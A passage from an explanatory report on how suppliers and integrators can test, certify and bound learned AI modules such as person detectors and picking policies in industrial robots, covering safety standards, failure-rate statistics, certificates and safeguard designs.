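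A's training records should show which images, labels, code and settings produced the network it sells, and how A kept the test images out of training. If A tries twenty versions of the network on the same test images and sells the best one, part of its good score is luck. TR 5469 suggests having a separate team do the testing. The records also matter when A repairs a weakness. If A adds images of kneeling people, training also changes the parameters the network uses to detect standing people, so A has to repeat all the tests, not only those with kneeling people.

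Tests should give a result for each condition. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) describes such tests for cameras that warn the drivers of excavators and similar machines. A test person stands or kneels in at least 20 positions, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet, and then stands in at least 10 more with about a third of the body hidden. The system must detect the person every time. The tester also puts a high-visibility vest on a cylinder about as tall as a small child, which the system must not report as a person. This test would expose a network that had only learned to detect bright orange.

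Buyers should know the programme's limits. The machine stands still, the test person is between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall and never lies on the ground, and there is no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke. The tester may also take the detection time, which must not exceed 0.3 seconds, from the supplier's documents.

Fault injection tests how the module responds to hardware faults. A changes one of the network's parameters, as a memory error might, reruns the test images and counts how many people the network no longer detects. The effect depends heavily on which bit changes. In the usual 32-bit format, an error in the last bit of a parameter of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while an error in the highest bit of the exponent turns it into a number with 39 digits. TR 5469 cites research in which networks proved fairly insensitive to such errors, and suggests using fault injection to find the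 vulnerable parts. A can also freeze, black out or delay the image, but none of these tests measures how often an intact network misses people.

Finally, A can give everything to an outside assessor. The assessor can check that the test images were separate, repeat a sample of the tests and ask about conditions that A left out.

### What the current documents ask for

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing safety standards can deal with it. The standards are sufficient for Class I, but have to be supplemented with other methods for Class II. No adequate methods are known for Class III. The software libraries that carry out a network's calculations may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

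The report also grades how the AI is used, from A1, where it can make automatic decisions in a safety function, to D, where it cannot affect one. A's detector is at level A1, so if its network were in Class III, the report would offer no way to justify using it. B's picking policy is probably at level C, which covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. If the policy often swung the arm towards people, for instance, it would trigger the safety function more often.

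TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a supplier could comply with. Its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), lists it as current. Its planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have requirements in Part 1 for suppliers to use with existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 will contain guidance and Part 3 examples. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Kurzidem and colleagues wrote that month that nobody could use the specification yet, and it still appears to be unpublished as of early December.

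The car industry is further ahead. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that has no fault but does not perform well enough, as in the case of the kneeling worker. Engineers collect "triggering conditions", such as low sun or a large box in someone's arms, test the system under them and keep searching for unknown ones. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) cites the 2022 edition of the standard.

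ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (first edition, December 2024), contains the cycle of requirements, data, training, evaluation and improvement that Kurzidem and colleagues used because they found no comparable method for machinery. A can use it too, but has to replace the roads, weather and traffic with warehouse conditions.

IEC TS 62998-1 covers machinery sensors that protect people where no product-specific standard contains all the necessary provisions. According to BSI, it emphasises systematic capabilities, so it covers more than random hardware faults. Leuze's certificate also refers to it. The technical specification is becoming a full standard, and a Slovenian catalogue lists the draft for sale as IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026) ("safety of machinery").

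AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage the developer writes down a claim, the evidence for it and the reasons the evidence is enough. The method starts from the safety requirements of the whole system, so A has to use those of its imaginary robot and mark them as assumptions. AMLAS is university guidance, not a standard. None of the documents in this group gives A a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation.

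### How much failure-free testing is enough

Suppose A tests its detector on *n* people and it misses nobody. If the true probability of a miss is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

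*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A detector with a higher miss rate than this would have missed at least one person in 95 out of 100 such tests. If A tests the detector on 3,000 people and it misses none, A can therefore claim a miss rate below 0.1%, the figure on its data sheet. If it misses one, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and A would need about 4,700 people to make the same claim.

DGUV Test's programme comes to at least 86 trials with an unconcealed person, if the tester repeats every pose in both outfits. Passing all of them supports a miss rate below about 3.5%. That evidence may be adequate for a camera that helps an attentive driver, but it would be far too weak for a robot that relies on the camera alone.

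The same reasoning works for hours of operation. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). When none occur in that time, the upper bound on λ is about 3/*T*. The table applies this to the performance levels. Its last column assumes that someone steps in front of the robot ten times an hour.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed | Machine-years | Misses allowed |
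|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 | 1 in 1 million approaches |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 | 1 in 10 million |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,425 | 1 in 100 million |

If people approach a robot ten times an hour, a detector that misses one person in 1,000 would fail about once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the limit for level d. A cannot convert the detector's miss rate into an hourly failure rate, because only C knows how often people will step in front of the robot.

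A could object that the performance levels mainly concern hardware faults, so a miss by an intact network should not count towards them. But the person the robot hits is no better off when the cause is a miss rather than a hardware fault. TR 5469 also derives acceptable failure rates for AI functions from the goals for the whole system, and Kurzidem and colleagues measured their network against performance level b.

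A fleet of a hundred robots running day and night would collect 3 million hours in about three and a half years, but those hours count as evidence only if A leaves the network unchanged and somebody notices every miss. A miss that hurts nobody leaves no trace unless another sensor recorded the person. Simulation is faster, but TR 5469 calls for evidence that the simulated results match real ones, and simulations still omit unusual situations that nobody thought to include.

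### Why video frames are not separate trials

If one person stands in front of a camera for 100 seconds, A has tested its detector on one person in one place. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 3,000 images in that time, but they should not be counted as 3,000 separate trials.

On a deliberately difficult set of 2,520 images, the network tested by Kurzidem and colleagues missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%. If they combined nine frames, the chance of missing a person in all nine would be 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the 10⁻⁵ limit for level b. They add that this calculation holds only if the frames are independent and the network has no systematic weaknesses. Their own pictures show that it has some, including one of a person bending down to tie a shoe. That person looks much the same in every frame, so a network that misses them in one will probably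 miss them in the others.

The comparison is also flawed because 4 × 10⁻⁶ is the probability for a group of nine frames, whereas 10⁻⁵ is a limit per hour. With ten approaches an hour and one group of frames per approach, the rate would be 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, four times the limit, even if the frames were independent.

Statisticians have a rough correction for such data. If each clip has *m* frames and ρ is the correlation between results in the same clip, *N* frames are worth about

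*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent trials. Suppose A films 1,000 approaches of ten seconds each and misses nobody in 300,000 frames. Counting frames, it would claim a miss rate below 0.001%. With a correlation of only 0.1, the frames are worth about 9,700 trials, and the bound rises to 0.03%. If the frames of a clip always succeed or fail together, they are worth 1,000 trials and the bound is 0.3%. A clean test doesn't reveal the correlation, because there are no misses to compare, so the cautious choice is to count approaches.

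Even approaches are not independent if the same few colleagues make all of them. Bermuth and colleagues combined three networks with different designs to monitor a worker who sorted returned parcels next to a robot arm. In 1,100 labelled images the combination found every person, and they write of "100% reliability", though only over a short time. The images show 10 people, in bursts of a few seconds at ten frames per second. With 1,100 independent trials, the miss rate would be below 0.3%. If the real question is how many kinds of people the system cannot see, there were only 10 trials, and up to 26% of people could be of such a kind. (The exact formula gives 26%, since 3/*n* is too rough for such a small number.)

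Bermuth and colleagues estimate that their system would need a mean time to dangerous failure of at least three years to reach any certifiable level. Showing this with 95% confidence would take nine failure-free machine-years under the zero-failure rule.

### Certificates for AI modules since 2025

The clearest claim comes from the Czech company Invanta, whose *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a SIL 1 certificate under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, for a camera that stops a machine when a person enters a critical zone. The trade weekly Technický týdeník identifies the certifier as TÜV and reports that AI recognises people and distinguishes them from trolleys and materials. The safety claim therefore seems to depend on the learned component, which would make the certificate an important precedent. But neither account gives the detection rate, the permitted lighting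 or clothing, or how the certifier assessed the network. An integrator should ask for the certificate and the safety manual before relying on the camera.

This camera is rated SIL 1, the lowest of the four safety integrity levels, so Technický týdeník is too generous in considering a workplace truly safe with it. Bermuth and colleagues note that ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, requires performance level d unless a detailed risk assessment supports a different level. An integrator of a large robot arm would need such an assessment or additional protection.

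The German company LUIS received a certificate for its EDGE AI camera on 27 March 2025. BG BAU, the accident insurer for the construction industry, had tested the camera under GS-BAU-70 and an earlier edition of GS-BAU-71, the programme with the test person and the cylinder. BG BAU therefore tested the network's ability to recognise people, but the programme covers a warning to the driver, not an automatic stop. For a newer model, LUIS's *The world's first safe AI camera* describes braking intervention only as an aim and gives neither a SIL nor a performance level.

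Other new certificates for robot sensors can be mistaken for precedents for AI. On 29 June 2026, the certification body exida confirmed performance level d for an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian firm Sonair (*EC Type-Examination Certificate*, 2026). All About Industries gives the sensor's probability of dangerous failure as below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Its safety function is to detect people, body parts and hazardous objects above a certain size, so it does not need to distinguish people from other objects. The certificate also refers to the old Machinery Directive.

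Suppliers that want a type-examination under the new Regulation can already find a notified body. The Danish Technological Institute offers these examinations in *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, for products such as a camera that detects people around robots. Its working definition of self-evolving behaviour includes networks whose training ended before use, so a supplier that applies to the institute has to treat its frozen model as self-evolving. The institute does not name any product that has passed.

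### Policy modules

There may be no such certificates for learned policies. The certificates that robot makers announce are for whole robots. In September 2026, for example, TÜV Rheinland presented certificates for the electrical, mechanical and functional safety of the humanoid robot AGIBOT A3 Ultra, according to China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026). None of these covers what a learned policy does with the robot's arms.

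Research on certification also tends to leave out the policy. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) concentrates on the protective stop and applies machinery safety methods as far as possible. These methods reach a limit, which the study calls the "fail-passive gap", because an ordinary arm with good brakes is usually safe once its motors lose power, but a humanoid falls over.

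Certificates are lacking partly because B's policy has no safety function, and so has no performance level to reach. If C limits the arm's speed and force independently of B's policy, C may not need the policy to be safe by itself.

Testing a policy is also slower. A can run its detector on thousands of recorded images overnight because the detector's output does not change the images. B's policy moves the arm, which changes what the camera sees next, so recorded images can show only the first action the policy would have taken. B therefore needs a robot or a simulator, and each trial is a complete pick. If B carries out 2,000 independent picks without a dangerous movement, the upper bound on the probability of one is 0.15% per pick. At 300 picks an hour, that still allows a dangerous movement about every two hours. To show a rate below one in a million hours, B would need 900 million picks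 without a dangerous movement.

B can still follow most of A's steps. It can analyse the hazards for an assumed arm, record who demonstrated the movements and at what speed, and report results for each kind of object. Fault injection is particularly useful because B can freeze or delay the camera image mid-grasp and measure how far the arm keeps moving and with how much force. These measurements apply to B's arm and gripper, but they give C an idea of what its own robot has to withstand.

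## Deciding how much safety to entrust to the module

Firm C has to decide what protects people when Firm A's detector misses them. If only the detector's output can stop the robot, a person it misses is unprotected, and C's safety case depends on the AI module. C could instead fit a laser scanner and a speed limit that work regardless of what the detector reports, and use the detector only to plan smoother routes. The module then performs no safety function, and conventional safeguards limit the harm it can do.

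Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, illustrate the difference between these designs with a driverless vehicle that learns to improve its routes. They considered it compatible with the old Machinery Directive if conventional software set its speed near people, but not if a learned program did, because nobody could assess the risk with proven methods. Their verdict is probably too strict today for a detector that stops learning before it is used, because they were considering a program that keeps learning in use and wrote before the new Regulation created a route for assessing learned safety functions.

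C can easily slip from one design into the other. Suppose C keeps the scanner but lets the robot drive faster because A's detector usually detects people earlier than the scanner does. A detector failure would now increase the risk, so the detector has a safety function whatever C calls it. C can check for this by imagining the robot without the detector. If C would then have to lower a speed, enlarge a distance or add a fence, its safety case relies on the detector.

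### From the risk assessment to a performance level

C starts by assessing the risks of the whole machine under ISO 12100, the general standard for this work. The steps are the same as in the Regulation, but a learned module makes the machine's limits harder to state. The technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 compares a driverless vehicle on fixed routes with one whose AI chooses its route and speed. The AI vehicle may meet people anywhere, change direction suddenly or enter a gap without enough clearance, and its brakes wear less predictably. The report concludes that ISO 12100 can deal with these risks as long as the AI stays within boundaries the manufacturer has set. The report excludes AI in safety sensors, so it helps C only with the bounded design.

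C then works out the required performance level for each risk that a control system has to reduce. The decision tree in ISO 13849-1 bases this level on whether the injury would be serious, whether people are exposed often, and whether they can avoid the harm. C's robot could crush a foot against a shelf, people work near it all day, and an alert person can usually step aside, so the required level is d. If people could not step aside, it would be e. If C made the robot so slow and light that it could only cause bruises, the required level would drop to b, and a less reliable safety function would be enough.

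Robots have a more specific standard, ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1, *Robotics* (ISO, 2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine, much as European law treats a bare robot arm. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers how integrators turn robots into applications and cells. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition.

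The old edition set level d for every safety function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that Part 2 now gives each function its own default level. An integrator can adopt the default or justify a different level with a more extensive risk assessment. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard form a separate class, usually at level b, but an arm that lifts warehouse goods is very unlikely to qualify. The table lists three of the defaults and the parts that would carry out each function in C's robot.

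| Safety function | Default level | Parts in C's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop when someone comes too close | d | Scanner or A's detector, safety controller, brakes |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | d | Speed sensors, safety controller, motor drives |
| Emergency stop | c | Button, safety controller, brakes |

Both parts became harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, but only under the old Directive. A robot that C sells under the Regulation will not get the same presumption of conformity until the standards are listed under the Regulation too. The driving platform also needs its own standard, ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks.

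The last step is allocation, in which C divides each safety function among the parts that carry it out and adds up their failure rates. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* quotes a Siemens example of an emergency stop in which the button contributes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the controller 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ and two power switches together 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, well within level e. Those parts are all conventional, and the calculation becomes misleading when one of the parts is a neural network.

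### Two failure rates for one detector

Suppose C relies on A's detector for the protective stop. The figures here are invented for illustration. The camera and computer that run the detector have 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous hardware failures per hour, the safety controller 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ and the brakes 0.5 × 10⁻⁷:

(3.0 + 0.2 + 0.5) × 10⁻⁷ = 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

Level d covers the range from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, so the chain qualifies, with about one dangerous failure in 300 years of continuous operation.

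Now suppose that the detector, with all its hardware intact, misses one person in 10,000, and that the robot meets 20 people an hour:

20 × 1/10,000 = 2 × 10⁻³ misses per hour

That is one miss every 500 hours, or about one a month if the robot works two shifts a day. This rate is more than 5,000 times the hardware figure.

The two rates measure slightly different things. The hardware rate is how often part of the chain breaks, and a broken chain may stay broken. If nobody noticed for an eight-hour shift, 160 people would approach a robot that could not react to them. A miss affects one person, and the detector may well report the next. Even if every hardware failure exposed 160 people, hardware failures would cause 6 × 10⁻⁵ unprotected encounters per hour, and misses would still outnumber these by more than 30 to 1.

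Many misses are harmless because the person steps aside or the robot turns off. If one miss in 100 ended in a collision, the collision rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, still 20 times the upper limit for level d.

A certificate of performance level d would show only the 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ figure, which is calculated from the failure rates of components. The assessor evaluates software by checking how the developer worked. The assessor could not have calculated the other figure without knowing how many people C's robot would meet, so C has to ask A for the miss rate and the evidence behind it, then multiply that rate by its own number of encounters.

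Better hardware does little to prevent the network's own errors. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes running perception, computation and control in parallel on two inexpensive processors as a path towards level d. Either processor can stop the robot if the other fails, but if both run the same network on the same image, they will miss the same person.

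### A laser scanner and a speed limit

The most common way to bound a module starts with a safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam around the robot, typically at shin height, and measures the distance to the nearest object in each direction. C programs two zones around the robot. When something enters the outer zone, the safety controller commands the motor drives to slow down and uses separate speed sensors to check that they do. When something enters the inner zone, the controller cuts power to the motors, and the brakes close. A faster robot needs more room to stop, so the zones grow with its speed. Nothing in this chain uses the output of either AI module, so the controller will cut the power whatever movement Firm B's policy commands.

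The main drawback is that the scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so the robot slows down for both. If the robot encounters 20 people and 40 pallets an hour and loses ten seconds each time, it loses a sixth of its working time, mostly to pallets.

For an arm that works right beside people, the loss can be much greater. ISO 10218-2 has a method called speed and separation monitoring, which continuously adjusts the arm's speed to the distance from the nearest person. It applies the separation-distance calculation in reverse, from a known distance to a permitted speed. If a person walks towards the arm at speed *w*, and the arm moves towards them at speed *v*, reacts after time *T* and then brakes at rate *a*, the highest permitted *v* satisfies

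*w*(*T* + *v*/*a*) + *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m* = *d*

where *d* is the present distance and *m* a safety margin. The terms on the left are the distance the person walks until the arm has stopped, the distance the arm covers before and during braking, and the margin.

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used a speed of 1.6 m/s for the person, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a braking deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 metres. With these values, the arm may move at 1.4 m/s when the person is two metres away and at 0.56 m/s when the person is one metre away. At half a metre, it has practically stopped. An arm under this rule completed 41 laps of a picking task and averaged 15% of its planned speed in a simulation that lasted a little over four hours and used recorded movements of a person nearby.

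C might keep the arm at the reduced speed of 250 mm/s instead of measuring the distance to people. If each pick with B's policy takes 12 seconds, including two metres of arm movement at 1 m/s, the slower speed adds six seconds. The robot then makes 200 picks an hour instead of 300.

C also has to limit how often the AI triggers the safeguards. Mattiuzzo and colleagues point out that the risk assessment has to assume some rate of demands on each safeguard, and that the learned strategy must not exceed it. One reason is wear. For a power switch or other part that wears with use, engineers calculate the mean time to dangerous failure from B₁₀D, the number of operations by which 10% of such parts have failed dangerously:

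mean time = B₁₀D / (0.1 × operations per year)

An update to B's policy could weaken a safeguard that contains no AI by triggering it more often. Suppose the safeguard's switch has a B₁₀D of one million and the robot runs 4,000 hours a year. With 20 stops an hour, the switch's mean time to dangerous failure is 125 years. If the updated policy keeps swinging the arm to the edge of its permitted space and causes 200 stops an hour, that time falls to 12.5 years, and the safety function may no longer reach its required level.

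### A filter between the policy and the motors

A command filter interferes less with the robot's work than a scanner that stops the robot. The filter checks whether each command from the policy would break a limit and, if so, replaces it with the closest command that would not. Some limits need only the joint angles, which the arm measures itself. C can use these angles to cap the arm's speed, keep the gripper inside a box in front of the shelf, and forbid the positions in which the arm blocks A's camera.

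A limit on the distance to people is harder to enforce. Parma and colleagues use a control barrier function, a number *h* that must not fall below zero. In their filter, *h* is the smallest distance the arm and the person would reach if the arm braked now, minus the safety margin. The filter accepts a command only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

so the remaining distance may shrink only in proportion to itself. With their γ of 9.65 per second, it may shrink by up to 0.97 m/s when 10 cm remain, but by less than 0.1 m/s when 1 cm remains. The arm slows smoothly instead of stopping abruptly at the limit. The filter repeats this calculation 500 times a second.

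They compared two filters with the conventional speed rule in the same simulation. One filter could move the arm away from its path without restriction, while the other had to keep it within a band around the path and could also slow the task down.

| Method | Laps completed | Target points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed rule | 41 | 100% |
| Filter without a band | 994 | 63% |
| Filter with a band | 789 | 93% |

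The arm did 19 times as much work under the filter with the band as under the conventional rule, although C should not expect a gain close to that from a robot that meets people only occasionally. The drawback is that the arm missed some target points, and for a picking robot each miss could mean an item left on the shelf or knocked off it. Without the band, the arm's evasive movements took it into the worker's space, so the filter replaced one hazard with another.

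Parma and colleagues conclude that their method mathematically guarantees safety, but their test on a real arm shows why C should not rely on that guarantee. When the person moved quickly towards the arm, the distance between them fell below the limit while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the motors could not reverse it fast enough. The filter also relied on a camera and a program that estimates the positions of 18 points on the body to locate the person. If the program misses the person, the filter cannot keep the arm away from them. In 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour, the filter found no solution in time and repeated its last command. A single repeat lasts two milliseconds and does no harm, but a safety assessor would want to know what prevents a long series of them.

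A filter that limits speed and workspace can run on a safety controller and count as a safety function, but a filter that depends on learned perception can't be more reliable than that perception. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that even a sound filter is evidence about only one component.

### A simple controller that takes over

C can also let B's policy control the arm freely until a supervisor program detects a possible problem and switches to a simpler backup controller. The backup might only be able to slow the arm, lower it and hold it still, but C can test it thoroughly because it does so little.

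The supervisor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent the harm. Suppose the robot drives towards a shelf at 1.5 m/s, and the backup needs 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². The robot travels 0.15 metres before it brakes and 0.56 metres while braking, so it needs 0.71 metres to stop. If the supervisor waits until the shelf is 0.6 metres away, the robot will hit it even if the backup works perfectly. Switching earlier is safer, but it interrupts more tasks that the policy would have finished without trouble.

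A research framework from Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute for safe software, combines a filter with a detector of unfamiliar inputs. When the inputs differ too much from the training data, control passes to a rule-based program, a safe stop or a human. This helps when frost covers a camera, but less when the policy makes a mistake in a scene that looks ordinary.

Fraunhofer IKS and Hitachi tested a combination of safeguards around a learned arm controller. *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers went through a list of general AI risk factors, worked out how each could affect the arm, and chose measures against them. The arm had to move a workpiece while a person entered its space in various ways. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der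 Produktion* (2026), over 10,000 simulated scenarios, every measure made the arm safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The safeguards sometimes intervened when the controller would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable, but a warehouse that pays for each pick may not. The tests also covered only the human behavior programmed into the simulation.

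C must decide in advance what the backup does in each phase of a task. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, calls for approved exit states, so that a robot responds appropriately to the situation when its permission to act is withdrawn. An empty arm can stop, but an arm holding a crate over someone's head should neither open its gripper nor stay there indefinitely.

### Hazards that remain after the robot has stopped

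These safeguards mostly prevent collisions by slowing or stopping the machine. Some hazards have little to do with speed, and stopping can create others.

If C cuts the power to the whole robot, for example, a suction gripper loses its vacuum and drops the item. European Union law (Annex III, section 1.2.6) requires that a held piece not fall when the power or network connection fails. C can choose a gripper that springs shut without power, or keep the gripper powered while the arm's motors are off. ISO 10218 now also includes a safety function meant to prevent normal stops, such as at the end of a shift, from accidentally releasing the load.

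The load itself may be dangerous. In 2018, a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital, according to EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. The safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying. A scanner that detected legs would not have prevented the accident. C would have needed a limit on the gripping force, a list of goods the robot must not handle, or both.

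Sharp objects undermine the limits on force and pressure that C might otherwise trust to protect people. ISO 10218-2 allows contact between people and slow, weak robots if the force and pressure stay below its limits. A padded arm that pushes with 100 newtons over 10 square centimetres exerts a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. A knife tip that applies the same force over one square millimetre exerts 10,000. The limits also depend on whether the robot traps a hand or only pushes it aside. C can calculate the force and pressure for its own gripper, but not for an item that B's policy has yet to choose. C therefore has to keep unpackaged blades off the shelves or rely on perception to recognise them.

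A robot that balances on two legs falls over without power, even if its joints are locked. RPTU, a German university, compares a humanoid with braked joints to a standing pendulum. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Siemens engineers built a conventional safety chain, with a light curtain and a certified controller, around a small humanoid. They ordered the robot to stand still instead of cutting its power. If the order arrives in mid-step, the robot has to put its foot down first, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall.

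Stopping took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds. The engineers put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds, but their figures add up to almost 1.3 if the radio link takes as long as its monitoring allows. A person walks two metres in that time. The robot stayed upright in all 12 trials in which the engineers interrupted communication. By the zero-failure calculation, that result is consistent with a fall in up to 22% of cases.

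The safe state of such a robot depends on the program that keeps it balanced. If that program is a learned policy, the integrator has to include it in the safety case, however many scanners it installs. C's wheeled robot avoids this problem, but C still has to check that the robot cannot tip over when it brakes hard while holding a heavy item high.

### Learned perception where other sensors are blind

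A laser scanner at shin height cannot detect a hand reaching into a shelf or a head under the robot's arm. A detector that misses one in 100 people in these positions would still warn of the 99 others, all of whom the scanner would miss. This is the best argument for letting A's module do more than plan routes.

Learned perception can also prevent unnecessary stops. The prototype in Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* distinguishes people from driverless vehicles, so a robot arm slows down or stops for people but keeps its full speed when only a vehicle comes near. It also uses conventional motion detection for people who are partly hidden or wear unfamiliar protective gear. The institute still describes the safety of AI components as an open issue.

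EHS Today argues that AI should never decide whether a robot stops for a worker, because nobody knows how a learned system will behave in every situation. The safety layer therefore has to follow defined, verifiable rules and work even when the AI is wrong. That is right for C's protective stop. At 20 encounters an hour, level d allows fewer than one miss in 20 million encounters, and A's evidence falls far short of showing that. But the argument holds only where a conventional sensor can detect the hazard. Where none can, the alternatives to an imperfect detector are to slow the arm, put up a fence or not have the robot do the task.

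Newer conventional sensors are narrowing this gap. Sonair's ultrasonic sensor, which exida certified for level d, covers a volume instead of a single plane. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* describes it as the first 3D sensor with such a certificate. C would still need A's module to tell people from pallets, but a mistake matters much more if C uses the module's classification to ignore an object.

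Combining sensors may not reduce misses enough. Suppose A's detector misses one person in 10,000 and motion detection misses one in 100. If the two fail independently, both miss one person in a million. At 20 encounters an hour, that is 2 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, 20 times the limit for level d. If both use the same camera, their failures are not independent, because a dirty lens can impair both.

The bounded design is therefore the better choice for most of C's robot. The scanner stops the wheels, the arm stays folded while the robot drives, and a filter on a safety controller limits the arm's speed and reach. Near the shelf, C can add a 3D sensor or keep the arm too slow and weak to injure anyone on contact. Relying on A's detector would make sense only where the possible injury is slight and the required level is therefore low. The SIL 1 certificate for Invanta's camera suggests that assessors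 may accept this, though at 20 encounters an hour even level b allows only one miss in two million encounters.

C can still run the detector without relying on it for safety, and use it to slow the robot early. Whenever the scanner stops the robot and the detector hasn't reported anyone, C saves the images and somebody checks whether a person was there. Over a few years, this would produce the record of misses that A cannot collect in its laboratory. However, the record would cover only people the scanner could see, and C needs the detector most for people the scanner can't see.

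## Testing the module in the finished machine and declaring conformity

Firm C has designed its robot, but nearly everything it knows about the two modules comes from tests on other machines. Firm A measured its module's detection rate with its own camera on its own mount, and Firm B counted successful picks with its own arm and gripper. Before Firm C signs the declaration of conformity, it has to test how well both modules work in the robot it is going to sell.

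### Policies in a changed set-up

Most experiments on this question use LIBERO, a simulated test in which a robot arm handles everyday objects. The best policies succeed in well over 90% of attempts. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published policies while changing one condition at a time, such as moving the camera up to twice as far away or turning it by 2 to 10 degrees. The table shows the success rates of two of the policies.

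| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |

New camera viewpoints and starting poses reduced performance the most, and C introduces both when it builds its own robot. Changes in lighting affected these two policies much less, but OpenVLA, an older policy that uses no wrist camera, fell from 76.5% to 4.4% under new lighting.

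Extra training solved only one of the two main problems. After Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings, it scored 92.8% with changed cameras, up from 55.6%, but only 30.3% with changed starting poses, up from 21.7%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a newer policy that handles changed starting poses (96.2%) better than changed cameras (60.9%). C can't tell which change will hurt B's policy without testing both.

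The published version of LIBERO-Plus wrongly adds strings of camera settings and other numbers to most instructions. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) compared results with and without these strings. Two related policies did up to 52 percentage points better without them. The other eight, including both in the table, differed by at most about 8 points, so this flaw does not overturn the main result.

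Many policies seem to have memorised where things are. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the target object from the scene in *LIBERO-PRO*, the arm still reached for where the object had been. The standard test hardly reveals this, because the target never moves in six of the ten tasks in one part of LIBERO. Ide and colleagues moved the target by 4 to 12 cm, to places where another policy usually succeeded. X-VLA and π0.5 had both succeeded in about 98% of the standard attempts, so a buyer comparing those scores would have seen no difference. With the object moved, π0.5 still succeeded in 89.5% of attempts, but X-VLA in only 22.1%.

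C can cause the same problem itself if it trains B's policy further on recordings from one customer's shelf. On one task, Ide and colleagues found that further training kept success at 100% for the standard object positions but reduced it from 93.3% to 34.7% for other positions. C would notice the drop only if it tested positions that are not in its recordings.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's set-up, such as its camera mounts, calibration and control rate. The average success rate of eight robot-control policies fell from 93% to 77% at the third of five severity levels, and to 51% at the fifth. Training on more varied images did not help with the changes that the cameras could not detect.

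### A new gripper or a new arm

In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) tested five published policies in simulation with different grippers. With the gripper used in training, the policies succeeded in 96 to 116 of 120 attempts. With three industrial grippers, none succeeded more than 30 times. The industrial grippers were suitable, since each could lift the test bowl under the control of an ordinary program.

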